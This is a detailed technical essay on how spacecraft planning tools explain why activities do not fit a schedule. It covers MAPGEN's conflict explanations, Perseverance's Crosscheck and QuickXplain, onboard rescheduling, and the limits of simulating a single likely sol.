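The two halves deliberately differ in detail. Bresina and Morris spelled out the constraints next to the new activity because the operator had just made those relevant by trying to add it. For the rest of the plan, they named only the planner's orderings. They expected operators to know the plan already, but usually not the orderings, which the planner added itself and MAPGEN's timeline didn't show.

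This is a reasonable way to keep the message short, but it depends on how well the operator remembers the plan. The second half of the message leaves out the length of APXS_2, which takes up more than eight hours of the window, and the 420 seconds that the planner kept between MB_ON and the pass. An operator who had just worked on APXS_2 would probably see the problem at once, but one who hadn't would need to find out why a two-minute switch-on, hours later in the plan, was limiting the start of a different observation.

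The message also gives no reason for putting MB_ON before the pass, and there may not have been one. This hardly matters to an operator who wants to repair the plan, since an arbitrary ordering is a good thing to change. But a scientist who heard only that there was no room for APXS_1 would wrongly think this had been shown for every possible plan. David Smith pointed out in his summer school slides, *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning* (2013), that a chain of temporal constraints can prove that one activity must come before another "given the other decisions". It doesn't prove that the same order is necessary in every possible plan.

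The source labels show whether reordering the plan could help. If a nogood contains no planner orderings, reordering won't resolve it, and somebody has to change a constraint, move a pin or drop an activity. If it does contain one, the activity might fit with a different ordering, but the opposite order may cause another conflict, so someone has to try it to find out.

### Finding something to move

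MAPGEN had no command for reversing the planner's ordering, which was the obvious remedy. An ordering disappeared only as a side effect of another change, such as removing one of the two activities from the plan. Even then, the planner added new orderings to keep the remaining activities in the same sequence, and these could block the new activity again.

The method therefore looks for activities to remove so that the nogood no longer contains any pair that isn't allowed to overlap. It first lists these pairs, which in the example are APXS_2 and MB, and MB_ON and the radio pass. MAPGEN couldn't remove only part of an activity, so the method replaces MB_ON with the whole of MB. It then looks for the smallest set of activities that includes at least one from every pair. MB is in both pairs, so removing MB is enough.

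With more pairs, finding the smallest set can take a long time. This is the vertex cover problem from graph theory. Bresina and Morris used a fast approximate procedure that they say never returns more than twice the smallest possible number of activities.

The operator was advised to take MB out, have the planner insert APXS_1, and then have it put MB back. When this was done, the planner moved MB to after the radio pass, and every activity fitted into the plan.

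Bresina and Morris add that moving MB made enough room for both APXS activities before the pass. Their figures don't support this if it means that both would finish before the pass, since together they take 60,599 seconds, still more than four hours too long for the 44,874-second window. The figures do indicate that MB no longer has to be switched on before the pass, so APXS_2, which must come before MB, no longer has to finish by then either. APXS_2 could start before the pass and continue collecting data during it. The method's list of pairs suggests that this was allowed, since it doesn't pair APXS_2 with the pass.

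Read this way, the example supports the method better than the paper's remark does. The planner had put a 120-second step before the pass when it could have gone after. Because of the sequence the scientists had set, an eight-hour reading then had to finish before the pass too, which kept another eight-hour reading out of the plan. An operator looking for something large to cut from the timeline might well have chosen one of the long observations.

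The system also gives a fallback if the first suggestion fails. The operator switches MAPGEN to a relaxed mode, which deletes all the planner's orderings but keeps the scientists' constraints. The operator then moves A and C as far apart as the explanation requires, turns full enforcement back on, and inserts the new activity. Bresina and Morris suggest this second because it can change more of the plan. In the example, the advice is to move "Plan_Start and/or APXS_2". This wording looks like the output of a template, since Plan_Start is a fixed moment that operators couldn't move. If the fallback also fails, the operator will probably have to give up something already in the plan, and choosing what to give up takes scientific judgment.

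### Conflicts the method can't explain

The method handles only conflicts that appear as soon as the planner adds the new activity's constraints, before it has tried any position for the activity. Bresina and Morris started with these conflicts because operators often seemed puzzled by them, though they don't report how many times this happened.

An operator can also ask to schedule an activity at a specific time that turns out to be impossible. The planner could extract a nogood by temporarily placing the activity at that time, so extending the method to this case looks fairly easy.

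It is harder to explain why an activity doesn't fit anywhere. Suppose the scientist in the invented sol would accept the measurement either before or after the calibration. Either order needs 105 minutes, and only 90 are available. Until the planner picks an order, though, the network contains no contradiction, so there is no loop to show. Each order produces its own nogood, and a proper explanation would have to combine them to show that the measurement fits neither before nor after the calibration, as long as both have to come before the drive. With more activities, there are more positions to rule out. Sometimes the planner rules one out only after a long search involving other activities, and Bresina and Morris say that even a combined nogood doesn't cover those cases.

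This is a major limitation, because a full day's plan fairly often has several short openings but no long one. The 2006 method would give an operator no explanation in that case.

The explanations also covered only time, because every constraint in MAPGEN's network was temporal and APGEN calculated energy separately. If an activity fitted on the timeline but used too much energy, the network contained no loop to turn into a message.

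Bresina and Morris's system didn't test its advice before showing it. The advice could fail because solving one conflict exposed another outside the original nogood. Because the planner's search was incomplete, the advice could also fail if the planner put the removed activities back in an unlucky order. The system would then generate a new explanation and new advice.

The researchers were still debating whether to change this. They argued that fully checking a suggestion would mean repairing the whole plan, a decision they wanted to leave to the operator. They also thought operators would understand the problem better by dealing with one conflict at a time. That may be true in training, but during a shift, an operator who removes MB, inserts APXS_1 and then can't get MB back has lost time and has to choose between the two. The program could at least have tried its three steps on a copy of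 the plan before recommending them.

Operators could also get too much advice. If three new activities had to run in sequence and none fitted, the system explained how to make room for each one separately, when a single suggestion for all three would have been more useful. A network can also contain many nogoods. Bresina and colleagues had considered showing the one that was easiest to understand, or looking for a constraint that several nogoods shared. Both ideas require a list of all the nogoods, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

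The paper works through one example in which the advice succeeded. Bresina and Morris were still examining nogoods from the mission to see how often the advice would succeed, and they had not done a user study.

### Changing the plan or changing the request

A planner can also suggest that people relax their requirements. Bresina and Morris compare their method with one that Stephen Smith and colleagues published in 2004 for explaining schedule conflicts. Both methods filter out detail about how the model breaks activities into parts. But the 2004 system's suggestions all seem to involve changing the problem, for example by shortening a task, moving its due date or letting it start earlier. That system could trace a conflict to a user's decisions as well as to choices made during the search, whereas Bresina and Morris's recommendations dealt only with the planner's orderings.

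In the APXS_1 example, a system that relaxed the problem might have suggested cutting 16,365 seconds from the new reading. That would have reduced its eight hours of data collection to less than three and a half, even though moving MB made room without shortening anything. So it makes sense to try changing the planner's own choices first. But rearranging the plan can't help when the conflict contains no planner orderings, or when the opposite orderings also fail. The operator then has to know which requests could be relaxed, and by how much.

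Later researchers worked on calculating that amount. The algorithm in *Resolving over-constrained temporal problems with uncertainty through conflict-directed relaxation* finds the conflicting constraints and weakens them as little as possible instead of removing them. It can also handle activities whose durations are uncertain. For the APXS_1 conflict, this kind of method could divide the missing 16,365 seconds between the two readings if the scientists first told the planner that both could be shorter. MAPGEN's users had no way to tell it which constraints were negotiable.

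Aliu (2025), in *Investigating Explanations of Infeasibility*, combines the two kinds of help in a tool for scheduling industrial tests. The tool identifies the groups of constraints that cause the failure. It then finds the smallest sets of constraints whose removal would make a schedule possible, and also proposes small adjustments to several constraints at once. An operator could use the groups to see who is involved in a conflict, and the suggested changes to negotiate with them.

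### Plan Advisor

Bresina and Morris hoped to apply their technique to the ground system then being developed for Curiosity and to collect feedback from operators there. A year later, they wrote that lessons from MAPGEN had influenced the design of that system, MSLICE. MSLICE includes a feature called Plan Advisor, which Hazelrig and colleagues describe in one line of a slide as a response to feedback from the earlier rover missions.

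The best guide to what Plan Advisor might do is a 2006 design by Aghevli and colleagues, including Bresina and Morris, who use the word "advisor" for the planner's role. The planner points out violations and can suggest new activities or constraints, but it changes nothing until asked. Even without a model of the spacecraft, it could find conflicts between the times people had requested and suggest ways to resolve them. The team planned to use it in this form on the Phoenix lander. For Curiosity, they wanted to generate a fuller model from the mission's dictionary of activities.

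In MAPGEN, an activity that didn't fit stayed out of the plan, and the operator had to ask why. The newer design lets the operator put the activity where they want it and see what is wrong with that position. This is easier to explain because the planner has to examine only one position. The operator is also less likely to run into an ordering that the planner chose without showing it. But if the operator selects "Fix Violations", the planner may remove an activity it can't otherwise fit, and the operator will still need to know why.

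Neither the design paper nor the slide describes Plan Advisor's messages, so it is unclear whether Curiosity's operators ever received the "no room" explanation. The operators also rarely enter constraints, and a planner can't report a conflict with a scientist's wishes if nobody has entered them.

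## How does Crosscheck show why Perseverance's planner dropped an activity?

Perseverance's planner is much simpler than MAPGEN was. Since the planner never revisits a placement within a run, another program can replay its decisions one at a time to find out why it dropped an activity.

Crosscheck explains dropped activities on the ground. After an operator asks Copilot for a schedule, COCPIT marks the activities that Copilot couldn't place and links to Crosscheck for the reason. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) gives the fullest account of how Crosscheck works. All three work at JPL, which built Crosscheck. They wrote the paper before the rover landed, so its examples come from test plans.

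### One pass through the activities

Copilot and the Onboard Planner share a greedy algorithm, which places each activity without considering how this will affect the activities it has yet to place. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, explain that the team deliberately kept the requirements loose enough to allow this. The planner didn't have to find the best schedule or fit in as many activities as possible. It didn't even have to schedule every activity the team had marked as mandatory, as long as it followed the priority order and broke no constraint.

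The planner doesn't backtrack, or undo earlier placements when it gets stuck, because the rover's computer is slow and the planner shares it with other software. Agrawal and colleagues expected one run to take about 60 seconds, and backtracking would have made it much longer. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that runs averaged 6 seconds in the first year of flight. The estimate was evidently cautious, but a planner that backtracks might still have been too slow, because backtracking can multiply the work many times over.

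Copilot doesn't backtrack either, although computers on the ground are fast enough to do so. The mission wanted this ground planner to prepare the team for the rover's planner. Backtracking might have produced better schedules, but they would have been less accurate predictions of what the rover would do.

"Priority" means an activity's place in the queue, which the ground sets. If the drive depends on a photo, the photo has to come first in the queue, or the planner would reject the drive before adding the photo to the plan. JPL also developed a "squeaky wheel" method for adjusting the order, which repeatedly schedules the plan and moves activities that failed nearer the front. Gaines and colleagues still described the simulation technique used to set priorities as a prototype in April 2022. Because an activity's place in the queue can differ from its scientific importance, an operator may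 find that an observation lost its slot to something that scientists care about less.

For each activity, the planner first works out valid intervals, which are stretches of time that satisfy one constraint for as long as the activity lasts. It does this for seven types of constraint:

- the allowed time window
- dependencies on other activities
- shared hardware
- states the rover must be in, such as having its drill stowed
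- states that the activity itself changes
- data volume
- which radio passes the activity may overlap

The planner then keeps only the times that appear in all seven sets of intervals. Here is an invented plan that runs from 10:00 to 16:00:

| Order | Activity | Duration | Requirements | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radio pass | 20 min | Fixed time | 11:50 to 12:10 |
| 2 | Drive | 2 h | Starts at 13:00 or later; arm must stay still | 13:00 to 15:00 |
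| 3 | Arm calibration | 1 h | Arm | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| 4 | Panorama | 30 min | Mast | 10:00 to 10:30 |
| 5 | Arm measurement | 1 h | Arm; between 10:00 and 13:00; not during the radio pass | Dropped |

The calibration goes at 10:00 because the planner uses the earliest allowed time unless somebody has given it a different preference. When the planner reaches the measurement, it finds these intervals:

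- The time window allows 10:00 to 13:00.
- The arm is free from 11:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 16:00.
- The radio pass leaves 10:00 to 11:50 and 12:10 to 16:00.

Only 11:00 to 11:50 and 12:10 to 13:00 appear in all three. Each of these openings lasts 50 minutes, and the measurement needs 60.

The sol had room for both arm activities, since the calibration could have started at 11:00, leaving the first hour for the measurement. Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledged this weakness from the start.

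If a long enough interval does remain, the planner starts a second phase and looks for an exact start time that also allows for heating, sleep and energy. It has to treat an activity and its preheats as one block, because the length of a preheat depends on when the activity starts. A start time fails if:

- the battery would fall below its minimum charge
- everything running at that moment would draw too much power
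- a preheat would fall outside the hours when that heater may run, or outside the plan
- the rover would be awake or asleep for less than the minimum time

The planner tests only some of the possible start times for an activity. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) compared three ways of checking whether the battery could support an activity and the awake time it needs. The most thorough calculated every start time that would work. JPL chose a simpler method called Probe, which tests one time in each interval, the one nearest to the activity's preferred start. Any start time Probe accepts is safe for the battery, but Probe can reject an activity that would have fitted a little later.

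In tests on plans of 20 to 40 activities, the two methods scheduled about the same number of activities, and Probe was faster. The thorough method did slightly better when the researchers looked only at whether the next activity in the queue would fit. Using Probe therefore seems to lose little. Still, when this planner rejects an activity for lack of energy, it means only that there was too little energy at the times the planner tried.

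### Finding the failure step

Crosscheck displays five timelines for each step of the scheduling run, showing the activities placed so far, those still waiting, those that have failed, the energy used, and the peak power. An operator can select an activity to see the plan as it stood when the planner reached that activity, along with the valid intervals for each of the activity's constraints.

An operator could find most causes this way, but it would take time. In the Onboard Planner's first year, plans averaged roughly 35 activities that people had requested, by Gaines's totals, and the planner added about twice as many of its own. Crosscheck therefore searches for the failure step, the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity can no longer be placed.

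Crosscheck uses a binary search to find the obstacle that kept the activity out of the plan. It moves the failed activity to halfway up the queue and runs the scheduler with only the activities ahead of it. If the activity still fails, the obstacle is in the first half of the queue. If it fits, the obstacle comes later. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until one step is left.

In the invented plan, Crosscheck first tries the measurement after only the radio pass and the drive, and it fits at 10:00. Crosscheck then adds the calibration, but not the panorama, and the measurement no longer fits. For a queue of 35 activities, this kind of search needs about six runs of the scheduler.

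*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the activity placed just before the failure step as being in "direct conflict" with the one that failed. Here, that activity is the calibration. There isn't always a conflicting activity to name, because an activity can fail even with nothing else in the plan, for instance when its time window falls when its heater isn't allowed to run.

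An activity can be the direct conflict without using the most time or energy. If ten observations each use a little of the battery's charge, Crosscheck shows the one that used up the last of the margin, although removing any of several others might have helped just as much.

### The smallest set of conflicting constraints

Crosscheck also works out which constraints conflict at the failure step. It first checks whether any single constraint has no valid interval. If each has one, it tests every pair, then every group of three, and so on. It stops at the smallest size that has a conflict and reports all the conflicting groups of that size.

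In the invented plan, any two of the three constraints leave room for the measurement. The time window and the arm leave 11:00 to 13:00 free, the time window and the radio pass leave 10:00 to 11:50, and the arm and the radio pass leave 15:00 to 16:00. Only the three together rule it out, so Crosscheck would report all three.

The valid intervals help an operator see which changes are worth trying. The second opening is ten minutes too short, but extending the time window to 13:10 wouldn't work because the arm's intervals show that it is unavailable from 13:00, when the drive starts.

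Agrawal and colleagues report that the largest conflicting set in realistic plans had three members. Sets are likely to be small for a mathematical reason. If every constraint left one unbroken interval, the intervals would overlap from the latest start to the earliest end. At most two constraints set those limits, so if the overlap were too short, those two would conflict on their own. A conflict can therefore require three constraints only if at least one of them leaves several separate intervals, as the radio pass does here.

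In the worst case, the search takes time proportional to n·2ⁿ, where n is the number of constraints. There are 2ⁿ groups of constraints, and the extra factor of n comes from Crosscheck restarting its calculations each time it moves to a larger group. This would be impractical with a hundred constraints, but Crosscheck first merges all constraints of the same type, so n is at most seven and there are at most 127 groups to test. Because of this merging, the search can find a conflict with "dependencies" without identifying which one. Crosscheck partly makes up for this by looking up the particular states or hardware that the failed activity shares with the activity in direct conflict.

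Because the search stops at the smallest size, it can leave other conflicts unreported. If two constraints conflict and a separate group of three does too, the operator learns about the group of three only after repairing the pair and scheduling again.

### QuickXplain

*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) had already presented a faster algorithm, which finds a minimal conflict by repeatedly dividing the constraints in two. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains that the algorithm first checks whether one half conflicts without the other. If so, it discards the other half. If not, the other half must contain part of the conflict, so it searches there and then returns to the first half for any other constraints that belong to it.

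Suppose QuickXplain receives the seven types of constraint in the order listed above. The first three (time window, dependencies and hardware) still leave room for the measurement, so at least one of the last four must contribute to the conflict. Further checks narrow this down to the radio pass. The algorithm then returns to the first three and finds that the time window and the arm are also part of the conflict, but the dependencies are not. This takes ten checks, not counting the initial one that confirms all seven conflict. Crosscheck would test 63 groups: seven of one constraint, 21 of two and 35 of three.

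*An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives QuickXplain's worst case as 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k checks, where n is the number of constraints and k is the size of the conflict. For a conflict of three constraints out of seven, that is about 13 checks. The number grows slowly as n increases, so QuickXplain could probably handle individual constraints without merging them by type first.

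Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that QuickXplain was more efficient, but this part of Crosscheck wasn't slowing the tool down. Crosscheck's method has an advantage for operators because it finds every conflict of the smallest size, while one run of QuickXplain finds only one conflict.

Junker's method also lets users rank constraints by importance, and it uses the ranking to choose which conflict to show. This feature might have been more useful than the method's speed, because a mission could use the ranking to steer operators toward constraints they can change. Crosscheck treats all types of constraint alike, although operators can widen a time window much more easily than move an orbiter.

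### From a conflict to a repair

Crosscheck explains failures in short notes that appear when the operator points to the failed activity. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity wasn't allowed to run during a radio pass that overlapped its time window. The failure step was the second step, right after the pass. Science planners couldn't move the pass or change the rule about overlapping it, so the practical repair was to widen the activity's time window.

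Yelamanchili and colleagues list three general kinds of repair. The operator can change the constraints on the activity in direct conflict, change something placed before that activity so that it moves, or change the constraints on the failed activity. In the invented plan, the operator could require the calibration to start no earlier than 11:00, and the planner would then place the measurement at 10:00.

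Moving the measurement ahead of the calibration in the queue would also work, without restricting the calibration. But the list doesn't include changing the priority order, and neither of the 2020 papers describes a note that explains why one activity came before another. This omission matters because the order can be the main reason for a failure. A scientist who asks why the calibration got to use the arm would learn that the planner considered it first, but not why it was ahead in the queue.

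Operators can check whether the calibration had to be at 10:00 by selecting it and looking at its own valid intervals, which show that it could have started later. But they have to think of checking, because the note on the measurement would read the same, that the arm was busy, whether the calibration could have started at only one time or at almost any time.

Operators must also choose a repair themselves after reading the notes, which can be difficult even for the people who built the tool. Both papers discuss what looks like the same failure, in which an activity's dependency conflicts with both its time window and its use of shared hardware. Yelamanchili and colleagues explain that the dependency requires two activities to run at the same time although both need the same hardware, and they suggest changing or removing the dependency. Agrawal and colleagues think a science planner is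 unlikely to be able to remove it and suggest moving the other activity. If the two activities must run at the same time on the same hardware, moving one won't help.

A missing state needs a different repair. In another example, an activity required the drill to be stowed, but nothing earlier in the plan stowed it. Changing the activity's timing would not have solved this, so the operator had to add an activity that stowed the drill or arrange for the rover to start the plan with it stowed.

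When an activity fails in the second phase, each start time the planner tried may have failed for a different reason, and Crosscheck lists every distinct reason. Agrawal and colleagues intended to add explicit suggestions for changing constraints. They reported that operators in test sessions could usually work out a repair from the notes but were unfamiliar with some of the vocabulary, including "valid intervals".

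### What used the energy

A shortage of energy often has no single cause, because every earlier activity has drawn on the same battery. For these failures, Crosscheck lets the operator select a time and see what had used energy up to then, with the largest users first. Agrawal and colleagues show such a list for 08:50:48 on a test sol dated 1 June 2021. These are its six largest entries, converted from watt-seconds to watt-hours:

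| Energy user | Energy (Wh) | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Preheat for mobility | 232 | 07:44:52 |
| Preheat for arm | 162 | 07:43:20 |
| Preheat for mast | 19 | 07:53:08 |
| Survival heating | 12 | 08:11:10 |
| Awake | 3 | 07:43:20 |
| "Comp 62 AG 2" | 1 | 07:37:50 |

The planner itself added all three preheats, which account for 96 percent of the energy in the ten entries the paper shows. The four entries that appear to be ordinary activity groups, including the one in the last row, together used about half a percent, so an operator would have saved very little energy by cutting an observation.

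Operators can't simply delete a preheat, though, because an activity needs it. The list shows which hardware is being heated but not which activity needs the heat. The operator has to work out that the mobility preheat is probably for a drive, then consider moving the drive to a warmer hour. That could save a good deal of energy, since 232 watt-hours is about 55 minutes of heating at the 253 watts Crosscheck lists elsewhere for the mobility preheat.

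The energy list can also mislead operators, because it includes every energy user since the start of the plan. Suppose the rover naps until its battery is full at 13:00, and an activity fails for lack of energy at 17:00. The morning's preheats may still be at the top of the list, but they didn't contribute to the failure, because using less energy in the morning would only have filled the battery sooner. Agrawal and colleagues recognized this problem and planned to show only the relevant energy users.

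The list for peak power avoids this problem because it covers a single moment. In the paper's example, the listed users draw about 622 watts at 09:50:05, including 489 watts for preheating mobility, the arm and the mast. An operator whose activity failed because of peak power could look for a time when fewer heaters were running, which could help even if the battery had plenty of charge.

### When another activity makes room

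The binary search assumes that once an activity is blocked, it stays blocked as the planner adds more activities ahead of it. Rodler uses the term "monotone" for this kind of property, meaning that if it holds for a set, it also holds for every larger set. Conflicts between constraints are monotone because adding a constraint can only remove possible times. Adding an activity to a plan usually removes possible times too, but it sometimes creates them.

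An activity that depends on a photo, for example, can't run until the photo is in the plan. A search that tried the activity without the photo would identify the wrong step as the cause of the problem. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had Crosscheck leave a dependency out of the trial runs until the activity it requires is in the plan.

States are more complicated because several activities may produce the same state. Suppose an activity needs the drill stowed, and either of two earlier activities could stow it. The first might fail to get into the plan while the second succeeds. If Crosscheck applied the requirement as soon as it added the first, it would report a failure that the second would have resolved. It therefore adds both before applying the requirement.

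Shared heating could break the assumption in a way these precautions don't cover. This is an inference from how the planner works, and the 2020 papers report no such case. Chi and colleagues note that the planner may extend heating already running instead of starting a new preheat. An earlier activity can therefore supply heat that a later one couldn't have obtained by itself.

Suppose a preheat for the mast may start no later than 16:00. An image has to begin at 16:30 and needs 20 minutes of preheating, which would start too late, at 16:10, so the image doesn't fit even in an empty plan. The planner then adds another mast observation from 15:50 to 16:30, with a preheat that starts at 15:30. If the planner can extend that heating, the image fits. If a third activity then uses the mast at 16:30, the image no longer fits.

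The image is blocked at first, then becomes possible, then is blocked again. Crosscheck could report either the heater's hours or the third activity as the cause, depending on which steps the binary search tests. In the full plan, only the third activity blocks the image, so an operator told about the heater would try to fix the wrong thing.

Sharing is less likely to help an activity that failed because the battery was too low, since the activity that came first has already used energy for the preheat. Sharing matters more for limits on when heaters may run. Probe might cause a similar problem, because an added activity can change when a valid interval begins and therefore which start time the planner tests.

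These cases may be rare, and Crosscheck could guard against them by trying the failed activity at every step instead of using a binary search. That would take about 35 runs for a typical plan instead of six. The scheduler runs that Chi and colleagues timed on a workstation differed by tenths of a second, so the extra runs would probably be practical on the ground.

### Rosetta and MAPGEN

JPL had already used a priority-based scheduler for Rosetta, the European spacecraft that orbited a comet. According to Yelamanchili and colleagues, its operators could see a static picture of each scheduling step and the valid intervals for each activity. But they had to compare the intervals by eye to find which constraints conflicted, and the display didn't identify the earliest step at which an activity would have failed.

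A picture of the intervals probably left operators with less to work out on Rosetta than it would have on Perseverance. Agrawal and colleagues explain that Rosetta's science campaigns competed for the same resources but didn't depend on one another. To explain a failure, an operator had to find out which campaign was using the resource that had run short. On Perseverance, the cause could also be a dependency, the state of the drill or a preheat.

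Both 2020 papers also contrast Crosscheck with MAPGEN, which they say did not explicitly indicate why it couldn't achieve the desired result. This is roughly true of what MAPGEN's operators could use, but a 2006 prototype by Bresina and Morris did explain such failures. Crosscheck's developers cite an earlier account of MAPGEN but not Bresina and Morris's work on the prototype.

Crosscheck can explain some failures that Bresina and Morris's 2006 method couldn't, such as the one in the invented plan, where two openings are each ten minutes too short. The 2006 method would have had to combine a separate conflict for each possible position of the measurement. Crosscheck can treat the earlier placements as fixed and show the openings directly. It also covers energy, heating and power.

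The 2006 prototype identified which parts of a conflict were the planner's own choices and looked for a way to rearrange the plan before anyone gave up a request. Crosscheck's notes leave that to the operator. Its explanations are also true only for the order in which the planner considered the activities, and a different order could have produced a plan that included them all.

Gaines and colleagues write that in April 2022 Copilot was still taking plans in which people had already fixed the start times, and adding only the heating and sleep. Crosscheck therefore mostly had to explain why a time someone had chosen wouldn't work. Since then, operators have been giving the planner wider time windows, which let it choose more of the start times. Crosscheck was still among the ground tools that Connell and colleagues described in early 2025. They wanted operators to discover that an activity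 didn't fit before the plan left Earth, so they could still change it.

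## How do operators see what the Onboard Planner will do and what it did?

Crosscheck explains a schedule that Copilot made on Earth. Once the plan reaches Mars, the Onboard Planner makes its own schedule and keeps replacing it, so the ground schedule is only a forecast. Operators need other tools to predict what the rover will do with a plan and to find out afterwards what it did.

### Sixteen schedules a sol

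By 29 January 2025, the Onboard Planner had run its scheduler 6,917 times over 429 sols, or about 16 times per sol, according to Reich and Chien. A timer triggers a run about once an hour while the rover is awake, and events such as a wake-up or an activity that ends early trigger the others.

The rover can't reschedule for every small delay. Gaines explains that a schedule can take tens of seconds to compute, but activities must start and stop within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. Scheduling also takes priority over the software that navigates during a drive, so frequent rescheduling could slow the rover down. The developers therefore split the work between two programs. Plan makes the schedules, and Plan Controller, which runs about once a second, carries them out.

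Plan Controller can shift start times without a new schedule, an ability the developers call flexible execution. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready to start, Plan Controller can "pull" it forward. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because the previous one is still running, Plan Controller "pushes" it later. If the delay gets too long, Plan Controller "vetoes" the activity, and Plan tries to reschedule it. Plan Controller also monitors actual temperatures, so an activity can start late on a cold morning even if everything before it ran on time.

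Agrawal, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty*, modeled how this would work when activities ran short or long. Chien, Agrawal and Chi (2019) reported in an earlier poster, *Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling*, that the method chosen for the rover recovered time from activities that finished early and coped reasonably well with those that finished late. Both studies were about the rover's performance, not how easily people could follow what it did.

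An activity can also be missing from an onboard schedule without having failed. A plan can hold up to 100 activities from operators, but the scheduler considers only a limited number at a time, to keep its runs short. The rest wait in a hopper until there is room. Parjan and Gaines tested this with 20 activities and a limit of 10. The first schedule contained 10 activities, and the next two runs each added five more.

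A problem with one activity can affect others that depend on it. In another of Parjan and Gaines's tests, four activities, A to D, each had to wait for the one before. B ran so long that C no longer had time to run. When D required C to be "finished", the planner dropped D too, even though D still had enough time. When D required C to be "finished or not scheduled", D ran. The second condition keeps activities in order without making the planner drop every later activity when one fails. The testers included it because the rover's mobility team planned to use it.

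Some causes are harder to guess. Suppose activity B may run only if activity X is not scheduled, but X doesn't exist in the current plan or the last two. The flight software treats any condition on a nonexistent activity as false, so B can't run, even though X is not scheduled.

At first, JPL limited how much a plan could change. In 2022 Gaines and colleagues described the first phase as "accordion" plans, in which activities ran mostly in sequence and the rover could sleep early if they finished early. Connell and colleagues write that in initial operations the ground tools automatically inserted constraints to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. Operators could then expect the forecast order to be right even if the times were wrong. Later capabilities let the planner reorder activities and add optional ones, which made it more useful but harder to predict.

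### One simulated sol

Before sending a plan, operators run the plan file that Copilot produces through SSim, a simulator based on modules of the rover's flight software. Connell and colleagues explain that SSim starts from the rover's telemetry, checks the plan file, makes a schedule and simulates the sol, including any rescheduling. Its output resembles the data the rover would send back, so operators can review a predicted sol in much the same form as a real one.

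The simulation still differs from flight in several ways:

- **Rescheduling:** Activities last for different lengths of time in SSim and on Mars, so the two don't reschedule at the same moments.
- **Battery charge:** SSim relies on a predicted charge, while the rover gets an up-to-date estimate each time it makes a schedule.
- **Temperature:** SSim relies entirely on predictions, while the rover can measure the temperature of its hardware.

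The same code can therefore produce a different schedule on Mars. Some of the errors tend to go in one direction because operators plan cautiously. Hazelrig and colleagues say Perseverance's ground power model is conservative. Operators can leave optional activities out of its energy budget, and these often run on Mars even when the model would have shown too little energy for them. Operators who know about this bias can allow for it only roughly. In March 2025 the team was also using three power models that it had not yet reconciled.

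The team originally wanted to simulate many possible sols for each plan so that operators could look for bad outcomes and prevent them before approving the plan. Hazelrig and colleagues call this idea "simulate the multiverse". The team later decided to simulate only the most likely case, send the plan, and react to problems that actually occur.

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the limits on a plan, such as dependencies, heating rules and science time windows, are generally enough to determine how the sol will go, even if some activities run in a different order. The team also doesn't have time to prepare plans with alternative branches, so the rover won't drill when they planned a drive. The flight software can resolve conflicts between activities and respond to faults.

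This argument is good for the rover's safety and the general outline of a sol, but weaker for a scientist who wants to know whether a particular image will be taken. Suppose each of ten activities has a 90 percent chance of ending close to its predicted time, independently of the others. All ten would do so on only about 35 percent of sols, so even the most likely course of a sol may have a low probability.

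Small differences in timing can matter a great deal. A hypothetical afternoon includes a drive, a radio pass from 15:10 to 15:25, and two activities that need the mast after the drive. The post-drive imaging takes 35 minutes and has priority. A cliff mosaic takes 25 minutes and has to fit between 14:40 and 16:00 because of the light. Neither activity can overlap the pass.

SSim predicts that the drive will end at 14:40. That leaves 30 minutes before the pass, which is too short for the imaging but long enough for the mosaic. The forecast therefore has the mosaic at 14:40 and the imaging at 15:25. But the result depends on when the drive really ends:

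| Drive ends | Post-drive imaging | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| By 14:35 | Right after the drive | 15:25 |
| After 14:35, up to 14:45 | 15:25 | Before the pass |
| After 14:45 | 15:25 | Dropped |

If the drive ends three minutes late, Plan Controller can push the mosaic to 14:43. If it ends six minutes late, the mosaic does not run that sol. If it ends ten minutes early, the mosaic runs 45 minutes *later* than forecast. A simulation of the most likely case does not show any of these outcomes. An operator could change the drive's duration and simulate the sol again, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

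A simulation can also show that a plan is acceptable without explaining it. In December 2025, Perseverance drove along routes that Anthropic's Claude models planned from orbital images and terrain data. R&D World reports that engineers tested the commands in a "digital twin" of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables. These checks could show that the commands were compatible with the flight software, but not why the models chose those routes.

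In addition to using simulation, JPL engineers reviewed images from the ground for these drives and made minor changes, for instance in a narrow corridor where sand ripples were clearer from the rover's viewpoint. An official quoted in *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) looks forward to AI tools handling kilometer-scale drives with as little work for operators as possible. If that happens, people will have longer routes to check and may have less time to do it.

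### Many simulated sols

JPL researchers developed ways to study more than one outcome. In a 2019 poster, Chien and colleagues describe the "squeaky wheel" method, which sets priorities using repeated simulations. Each simulated sol includes several schedules, as on the rover. The method can also adjust preferred times, and its main aim is to schedule more of the mandatory activities. The researchers tested it on nine types of sol and concluded that good settings could improve the planner's performance.

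This kind of search can make a plan more reliable even if operators never look at the simulated sols. In the hypothetical afternoon, it might move the mosaic ahead of the imaging in the priority order. The mosaic would then run before the pass or right after it, whether the drive was early or late.

Operators might also want to see the range of possible outcomes. *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a display designed to show how much the execution of a schedule could vary. With a display like this, the scientist could see that the mosaic could easily be dropped, even if the most likely sol included it.

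Ramaswamy and colleagues' preliminary results suggested that the display made operators more confident in the automated scheduler and more likely to adopt it. That is encouraging, but a more confident operator could still be wrong about when the mosaic would run. If a planner sometimes drops activities, a good display should probably make operators less confident about some parts of the plan.

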